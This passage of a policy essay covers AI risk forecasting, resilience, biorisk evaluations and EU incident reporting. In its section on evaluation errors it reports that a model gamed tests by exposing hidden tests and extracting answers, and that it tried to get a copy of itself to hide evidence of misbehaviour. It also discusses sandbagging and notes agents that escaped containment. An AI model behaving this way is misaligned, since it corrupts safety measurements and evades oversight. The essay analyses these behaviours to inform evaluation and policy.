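The two approaches can make up for each other's weaknesses. Policymakers would choose an indicator, a threshold and a response, and estimate how long the response would take. An independent body would regularly publish the indicator's current level and the range of plausible doubling times. Preparation would begin once the time left before the threshold might be shorter than the response takes. The response would become compulsory once a model reached the threshold.

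Combining trend tracking with thresholds only works if companies and agencies are also required to prepare. Otherwise they can agree that the trend is worrying but still wait for the threshold, and the response will be as late as it would be with thresholds alone. The combination therefore needs two triggers, one based on the time left before the threshold and one based on the level reached.

They should also rest on different standards of evidence. For preparation, it makes sense to use the fastest plausible doubling time. In the example, a government that starts at once and then sees the slowest trend is ready about 225 days early. It has spent money sooner than necessary, but it hasn't restricted anyone. If it waits until the horizon reaches 8.8 hours, and the horizon doubles every 89 days, it is ready 200 days late. The compulsory measure should require a test result, with a margin for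 error, because acting on a forecast could burden developers over a capability that no model has yet.

If policymakers had chosen the same 32-hour level and one-year response in the spring of 2025, and used the seven-month doubling time METR had just published, they would have started preparing at a horizon of about 8.8 hours. Opus 4.6 was the first model METR measured to reach that level, in February 2026. With an 89-day doubling time, they would have started at 1.9 hours, which o3 passed in April 2025 by METR's later figures. That would have given them ten more months to prepare. They would have had some reason to choose the faster rate, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* mentions a possible acceleration since 2024, but the possible acceleration was easy to dismiss at the time.

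For a response that takes a year, the forecast adds almost nothing at present, because the fastest plausible trend nearly always justifies starting now. The forecast is more useful for deciding what can wait, such as a measure that takes three months, and for showing when a planned response has become too slow and needs replacing with a faster one.

Companies would also have a strong interest in which series and starting date the official estimate uses, since moving the start from 2024 to 2019 more than doubles the doubling time. Policymakers should therefore fix both beforehand, along with a procedure for changing them. The estimate would also have to cover models that companies use internally. METR's figure for Anthropic was higher than the 1.7 in the company's recent system card because METR included unreleased models, so a trend based only on public models would have started the preparation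 later. Without a disclosure requirement, companies decide how much of the trend outsiders can see. OpenAI argues that laboratories should be required to track and publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up AI research.

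## Building resilience whatever the forecasts say

A trend gives policymakers a date to prepare for, but the date is right only if the trend continues. Some researchers prefer policies that are worth having whichever forecast comes true. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a professor and a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton, make a widely discussed case for such policies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, which means acting before a harm occurs to reduce the damage it would do.

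### Why they distrust the probabilities

The rule for choosing between acting now and waiting depends on p, the probability that a harm is real. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an earlier essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can supply a usable p for human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

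That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
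| Forecasting experts | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the AI experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the forecasters' lower quartile. That compares the high end of one group with the low end of the other, and the medians differ only by a factor of about eight. But even that difference is far too large for a rule whose answer can change when p moves from 5 percent to 4 percent.

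Track records can't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. This forecaster exaggerates rare risks, sometimes hugely, but the error affects only about one forecast in a hundred and usually worsens the forecaster's score only slightly. If ε is the lowest figure the forecaster will give, the number of forecasts needed to detect the error grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts. At 1 percent, that is about a hundred million forecasts. The number is so large partly because the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, a rough calculation gives about 100,000, still far more than anyone could make about events like these.

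They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they hold that those who want to restrict other people's freedom must justify it. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

A reader, Aryeh Englander, objected on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. He is right that neither claim follows from the unreliability of forecasts, so they need separate arguments against restrictions.

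Another reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts let people track who is usually right. That works for frequent events, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones such as benchmark results. Their criticism therefore applies less to trend tracking than to estimates of extinction.

### Measures that help in many futures

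Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They call three groups of measures "no regret" policies. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. The second builds capacity, for example by hiring technical experts to work in government and requiring transparency from developers. The third includes early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Much of this overlaps with the evidence-seeking rules that Casper and colleagues propose, so people who disagree about extinction can still support many of the same laws.

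The earlier rule shows when a measure really is free of regret. Suppose it costs C and protects against both AI-related harms (A) and other harms (B). It is worth having when

p_A·L_A·e_A + p_B·L_B·e_B > C,

where p, L and e are the probability, the loss and the share prevented, as before. If the second term alone is larger than C, nobody needs to know p_A. Hospital backups may pass this test, because they also protect against fires and ordinary criminals. A system that watches only for dangerous AI agents has no second term, so its value still depends on how likely the danger is.

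A fourth group of measures, such as releasing open models and encouraging competition, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course, although a government could not recall open models already released.

They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open models. As training gets cheaper, they argue, enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. A market with few models would also be more exposed to the shared flaws that Kolt and colleagues describe. These are good reasons not to rely on restrictions alone, but weaker reasons to refuse a temporary restriction that gives defenders time to prepare.

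The *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* (2026), which three researchers developed with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, also shifts the emphasis from prediction to resilience, according to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* The guide aims to reduce vulnerability, limit the spread of harm and preserve the capacity to adapt. A group of hospitals that all use the same AI system might pursue these aims, respectively, by training staff to work without it, keeping a fault in one hospital from reaching the others, and avoiding a contract that ties them to one supplier for ten years.

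Dependence on AI can grow while experts still disagree about how likely the risks are. The share of firms in OECD countries that use AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025.

RAND (2026) recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy and criticizes the current wait-and-see approach for failing to strengthen institutions. Bo Li of the International Monetary Fund told governments "not to lock your policy into one view" of AI's capability or speed of adoption, according to NewsGhana's *IMF Warns Governments Not to Lock Policy on Single AI Outlook*.

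### How society resists, absorbs, recovers and adapts

Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into four functions. The table applies them to a cyberattack on a hospital and to an outbreak caused with AI's help.

| Function | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist: make the shock less likely or less severe | Staff need more than a password to log in, and testers look for weaknesses | Companies that make DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences and check their customers |
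| Absorb: keep vital services running | Separate networks contain the infection while backup systems take over | Detection networks find the disease early, and contact tracing and quarantine slow it |
| Recover: restore normal life | Technicians rebuild the systems from offline copies without paying a ransom | Health services distribute stockpiled vaccines, antibiotics and equipment |
| Adapt: be less vulnerable next time | The hospital reports the incident, and incentives reward better security | Governments strengthen international biosecurity rules |

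These measures don't depend on knowing how much an AI model helped the attacker. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* mentions an apparently AI-assisted cyberattack that forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline in late 2026. The ministry needed a way to keep working whether or not AI had helped.

Strengthening one system may achieve little if another that it depends on remains weak. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

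*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) groups resilience measures by when they interrupt a harm. Society can make a dangerous use of AI harder or less attractive (avoidance), stop that use from causing an initial harm (defence), or limit the damage that follows (remedy). Against an attack on the power grid, avoidance might mean an international agreement to prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence might mean using AI to find and fix flaws in the grid's software, and remedy might mean backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

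To keep up with AI, society has to repeat a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and compare their costs and effects.
3. Carry out the best ones, measure whether they work, and start again.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle. By that definition, a country with a full vaccine stockpile isn't resilient if it needs ten years to respond to a new threat.

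They favour adaptation partly because restrictions on developers get harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. But they see adaptation as a complement to restrictions, and recommend that companies release new models in stages to give society more time to adapt.

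### Whether the measures would work in time

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks, and their examples come from harms that didn't involve AI. Kapoor helped write that assessment, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. Yet in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track," which is more confidence than the evidence supports.

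Narayanan and Kapoor argue for relying on familiar defences on the grounds that AI doesn't change what those defences have to stop. Someone who gets advice from a chatbot still needs dangerous materials and equipment, so restricting access to them should work as well as before. This is a strong argument about a single attacker, but AI could also increase the number of attempts. If there are ten attempts a year, a defence that stops 99 percent of them lets one through every ten years on average. If AI raises the number to 1,000 a year, the same defence lets through an average of ten every year.

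Time is a bigger problem. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm, and they worry that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because organizations change slowly. That would make the problem worse, because the defenders are often organizations too, such as hospitals and water companies. In AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change.

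Advocates of resilience argue that defenders can use AI too, and can search their own systems for flaws before attackers find them. There is some evidence for this in cybersecurity, where Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly foiled attempts to exploit a software flaw in 2025. But organizations such as hospitals still have to install the fixes, and the same tools can help attackers. The argument is weaker in biology, where a study cited by Bengio and colleagues suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

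Recovery is also no use against a harm that nobody survives. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also expect many defences against human attackers to work against a misaligned system. But a speculative risk may still be large, which is a reason to keep measuring it, as astronomers did with YR4.

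The benefits of resilience are spread across society, so each company or agency has reason to leave the cost to others. Bengio and colleagues list £4 million in grants from the UK's AI Security Institute and $10 million from Anthropic for research on AI's economic impact. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on AI resilience is only one of several causes that money will support.

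Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They blame a slow federal government and the fact that measures aimed at AI companies are easier to justify than measures aimed at society at large. They warn that policymakers who don't invest will be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. The warning is fair, but it also means that anyone who opposes restrictions now is betting that governments will make investments they have so far avoided.

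Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, appeals to national self-interest. He argues that a country's advantage from AI depends on its gains minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles these problems well could therefore overtake one that builds the best models first.

### Deciding what to protect first

Even a government that accepts the case for resilience can't afford every useful measure at once. Suppose it has $100 million, enough for either hospital backups or a medical stockpile. The backups would prevent $300 million of losses in a major cyberattack, and the stockpile would prevent $30 billion in an engineered outbreak. The backups are the better purchase only if the cyberattack is more than 100 times as likely as the outbreak. The government therefore needs some idea of the ratio of the two probabilities, even if it doesn't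 know either one exactly.

Monitoring can supply part of that. Bernardi and colleagues would collect information at every stage, including reports of large training runs, tests before release, data on how people use AI, and incident reports. If tests showed hacking abilities improving quickly while attempts to buy dangerous DNA stayed rare, the government would have a reason to pay for the backups first. It would also need to check that DNA sellers were screening their orders, since a low count might only reflect a lack of screening.

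Narayanan and Kapoor also want monitoring. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warn against the "false comfort of prediction" but describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system. It would identify when agents have crossed capability thresholds for major real-world effects in particular fields, which they describe as awareness of the present, not prediction. Like other threshold-based warnings, these would come too late for defences that take a long time to build, so a government would have to start those earlier, either because they are worth having anyway or because of a forecast.

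To spend well, governments also need to know how vulnerable society is, and no test of an AI model can show them that. Bengio and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their answers measure confidence rather than actual preparedness. A government would learn more by having hospitals disconnect their main systems for a day and timing how long they take to restore patient records from backup.

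## Whether the indicators measure the risk

Threshold triggers and trend forecasts both fail if the test results behind them are wrong. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the trigger fires too late and the forecast predicts the danger later than it will arrive. If a test exaggerates an ability, developers pay for safeguards they don't need. Accurate tests matter less to supporters of resilience, but everyone else needs to know how closely the results match the real danger. Biology is the best field in which to check this, because researchers there have studied what novices can do in a laboratory as well as how models perform on written tests.

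### The precautionary ratings of 2025

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early attempt to build an indicator of biological risk. Fifty biologists and 50 students worked on five written tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

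OpenAI wanted the study to work as a "tripwire" but found two problems. Nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous. The usual significance tests are also designed to limit false positives, while a false negative from a tripwire may do much more harm.

By 2025 the gains were larger. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters that block a narrow class of weapons information, as well as more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. But its policy required them for any model it couldn't show was well below the threshold, which was the ability to substantially help people with a basic technical background obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

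The most important result came from a planning exercise in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. According to Anthropic's system card, people with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. People who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the danger. With such small groups, this caution was sensible, because the ratio would have reached 2.8 if the internet group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25.

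The thresholds are harder to defend. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that Anthropic doesn't explain where its thresholds come from, and that five times 25 percent is 125 percent. If 100 percent is the highest possible score, no model could have reached a ratio of 5 in this exercise.

Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks, where a score below 0.5 would have ruled the danger out and one above 0.8 would have ruled it in. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and far below the threshold of 27. Everyone in the planning exercise made critical errors, whether or not they used the model.

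In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biology and chemistry. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) concedes that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models had been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. Outside experts found that the agent might compress days of research into minutes, but also that it made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI soon gave one of its GPT-5 models the same rating for the same reason.

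### A trial with real laboratory work

All of this evidence came from writing and answering questions. Anthropic ran one small laboratory test in 2024, in which eight people did basic tasks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the people with Claude did no better than those without it, and that both groups did surprisingly well. By then, the company was co-sponsoring a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

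*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial funded by the Forum and a nonprofit, Sentinel Bio. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

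The main measure was whether people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). On the cell task alone, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. A modest benefit is most likely, because people with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

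The trial's designers expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. Fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The lack of a significant difference on the main measure is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied computer-based work and reached a very different result. Novices who used language models were far more accurate than novices who didn't, and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

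| Study | What people did | Result with a model, relative to the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Anthropic | Wrote a plan | 2.53 times the score |
| Hong and colleagues | Worked in a laboratory | About 1.4 times the success rate per task |

The studies used different models and scoring, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they fit an old objection from people who doubt the biological risk, that the hard part is manual skill nobody can learn from text. Participants in the laboratory trial, for instance, rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

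Another explanation is that the models frequently gave wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found when they reviewed the participants' conversations with them (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). Hong and colleagues had noticed this too, especially for the DNA task. This explanation matters because developers can correct bad advice much faster than a novice can acquire manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. A result from mid-2025 models is therefore a poor guide to current ones, although the improvement in advice doesn't show that novices would now succeed more often.

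### How the trial bears on the earlier decisions

Opus 4 was among the models in the trial, so the result is directly relevant to Anthropic's decision, but it doesn't settle whether the ASL-3 protections were necessary. People who thought them unnecessary can cite the 5.2 and 6.6 percent figures, while supporters can cite the upper end of the interval.

Anthropic had to decide on the protections a month before the trial began, when the evidence consisted of written tests that a model had nearly failed. If the protections later proved unnecessary, that alone wouldn't make the decision wrong. Only a large effect in the trial would have vindicated the decision, and the protections would have looked unnecessary only if the results had ruled out anything more than a small effect.

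The trial also differs from a real attack in ways that could make its success rates too high or too low. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention or combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would, so in this respect the rates are probably too high. But an attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks and might be more determined than a paid student. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

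Another problem is deciding how large a gain is dangerous, a question OpenAI couldn't answer in 2024. In the earlier invented example, a government that expected five attacks a year could accept a rise of only 0.2 percentage points in each attacker's chance of success. A trial would need roughly 200,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 6.8 percent. Laboratory trials can rule out large effects, but if a small effect is enough to worry about, no practical trial will rule it out.

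### Three readings of one model

Cheating by models has created a different problem for the time horizon, which METR estimates from a model's success on tasks that people have timed. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same setup (METR, 2026). On one task, the model submitted code that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR got three different results, depending on how it scored such attempts.

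| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest reading is about 24 times the lowest. With a doubling time of 131 days, that gap equals about 600 days of progress, so the choice of scoring method matters more than most disputes over trend lines.

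Each choice can mislead. Counting cheating as failure makes the reading too low if the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success makes the reading too high, because finding a bug in a test doesn't show that the model could do the work. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The suite had few of those to begin with, which is why the middle interval extends beyond 11,000 hours.

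METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable way to judge one model, but analysts who use the trend to interpret a doubtful measurement can't then use that measurement to check whether the trend has changed.

### Which way the errors run

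Several known problems make a reading too low, and others make it too high.

| Problem | Usual effect on the reading |
|---|---|
| Testers fail to draw out what the model can do | Too low |
| The model recognizes a test and underperforms | Too low |
| The model cheats and testers count it as success | Too high |
| The model finds the answers online or saw them in training | Too high |
| The test leaves out practical obstacles, such as laboratory work | Too high |
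| Models reach the top of the scale | Hides further progress |

The first problem, weak elicitation, affects nearly every test. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompts or further training might reveal more capability. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using the same models, so the novices were not getting all they could from them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. With more practice, participants in both studies might do better even if the models stayed the same.

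When a model recognizes a test, the result can be wrong in either direction. The model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave better than it would in use. Recognizing the test can also help it look for the hidden answers, which raises its score if nobody notices. METR saw substantial awareness of the testing environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

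METR found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI had evidently been able to catch and report it. This gives some reassurance about crude misbehaviour, but very little about misbehaviour that a model conceals. METR adds that a future model with far fewer incidents might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. The number of incidents is therefore hard to use as an indicator, since a fall could mean that models are misbehaving less or that they are hiding it better. METR thinks that telling which is true would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

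Saturation, the last problem in the table, affects triggers and trends differently. Anthropic had set a trigger on a virology test at the level of human experts, who average 22.1 percent. By the time it tested Opus 4, an earlier model had already passed that level, so the trigger could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from its predecessor. Ho and Berg didn't consider the test saturated, because models were still well below a perfect score. The test could therefore still show a trend after it had stopped being useful as a trigger. Once scores approach the maximum, the trend flattens, and progress seems to slow when it may not have.

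A constant error distorts a trend less than a changing one, because it shifts the dates but not the doubling time. Suppose the true horizon doubles every 131 days, but over a year models go from showing all of their ability in tests to showing half. The measured doubling time would then be about 204 days. Policymakers would think they had much more time than they do, and they could not detect the error from the curve alone.

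Nobody can add these errors up to get a corrected reading. In biology, written tests probably overstate what a novice can do, while poor use of the models leads to underestimates. Nobody knows which error is larger for 2026 models.

### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

When the evidence is this unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose policymakers would tolerate a doubling of novices' success rate. The interval from the laboratory trial, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 2, so developers who had to rule out the danger would fail, and the safeguards would stay. The safeguards would go if a regulator had to prove the danger, because the trial doesn't even show that models help novices. The two rules agree only when the whole interval lies on one side of the tolerable level. If policymakers would tolerate a tripling, neither rule would require safeguards.

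Poor tests lead to more safeguards if developers have to rule out danger, but to fewer if regulators have to prove it. A developer who wants lighter safeguards therefore has a reason to pay for better tests under the first rule and to avoid thorough testing under the second.

The first rule also handles gradual change better. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a regulator waiting for proof may never see a clear point at which the danger arrives. Wrongly omitting a safeguard could also do far more harm than wrongly adding one when the danger is an epidemic and the safeguard is a filter on a narrow set of topics. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT Agent without such measures. Ho and Berg, who are sceptical of the tests, still judged Anthropic's decision largely justified.

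The strongest argument against the rule is that a developer may be unable to satisfy it. Only low scores on the biology tests are reassuring, so once models score highly on all of them, "cannot rule out" partly reflects the weakness of the tests. The phrase could also apply whether the chance of danger is 1 percent or 60 percent, so officials who read it in successive system cards learn little about whether the risk is growing. The safeguards have drawbacks too, and Anthropic acknowledged that its filters might sometimes block legitimate questions.

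The rule also binds only companies that test their models, since a company that runs no tests never has to announce that it can't rule out a danger. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. If the rule is to reduce the risk and not just burden the more careful developers, it has to treat a missing test as a failure to rule out the danger.

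On balance, the rule suits safeguards that are narrow and easy to remove, but it is a poor basis for halting development, which would be a far greater sacrifice. Even for narrow safeguards, developers should say how large an effect they need to exclude and what evidence would be enough. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but didn't say what result would justify that conclusion. It could have required a laboratory trial that excluded a doubling of the success rate. By that standard, the protections would have stayed in place after the 2026 trial.

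## How warnings reach governments

A developer usually knows about a worrying test result or an accident with its model before any government does. Officials find out if the law requires the developer to tell them, if the developer volunteers the information, or if an outsider notices. The European Union relies mostly on legal duties and Britain on cooperation. The United States has state laws and voluntary federal arrangements.

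### Serious-incident reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days for a first report, and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists them.

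| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the one for reporting a stolen model, so the deadlines seem to depend more on how quickly the harm could spread than on how bad it is.

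The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also monitor the media, research papers and incident databases for signs of trouble, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them.

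Reporting deadlines don't help until the developer knows what its model has done. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, points out that OpenAI didn't realise for several days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Near misses are a bigger gap because they don't trigger a report on their own, though a developer includes data on them when they seem connected to a serious incident. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems also covers only serious incidents and widespread infringements, according to the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). If a guardrail stops an agent at the last moment, the AI Office may never hear about it, even though early-warning systems most need to record this kind of event.

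Governments can learn about a new model's risks without waiting for an accident. Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report on the model's characteristics, risks and safeguards before they place it on the market (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Meta has not signed, so it must follow the AI Act but hasn't accepted the code's timetable.

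Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes three formal routes for others to contact the AI Office. Engineers, contractors and other insiders can report anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint against its developer, but not anonymously. The public can use a complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. None of these routes therefore covers an independent researcher who finds an escaped agent on a public website.

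That case is realistic. In September 2026, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left about 18,000 messages on a German wiki. The Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report, according to an AFP story in The Standard. It is unclear from the spokesman's statement whether the report arrived before the researchers published.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act also lets independent experts issue warnings. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 people to renewable two-year terms. Its members, most of them academics, include Yoshua Bengio. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists alerting the AI Office to systemic risks among the panel's main tasks.

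Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets the scientific panel issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and reasons. The panel can include information it gathered on its own initiative, so it doesn't have to wait for a company's report.

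"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, which suits a warning. But an alert also needs the votes of a simple majority of all members (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025)). With 60 members, that means 31. A few specialists who understand a danger in virology, for example, must first persuade many colleagues from other fields. This protects developers from careless accusations but makes a lone expert's early warning less likely to be issued.

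An alert under Article 90 doesn't oblige the Commission to act. After informing the board of national representatives, the Commission "may" use its powers to look into the matter. Article 90 is therefore a way to bring a danger to the Commission's attention, not a threshold that automatically triggers action.

It is unclear whether the panel has ever issued an alert. The European Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions none, but the panel sends alerts through a secure interface, so the public might not know about one. At that meeting, members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on cyber risk, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

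The panel has had some influence even though it is not known to have issued an alert. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. Members then supplied questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Informal advice like this is quicker than collecting 31 votes, but it works only while the Commission wants to listen.

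### What the Commission can demand and order

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, Mondaq reports. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. In October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, according to cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

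These requests are legally binding. If a developer ignores one or gives a misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can then require corrective measures and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

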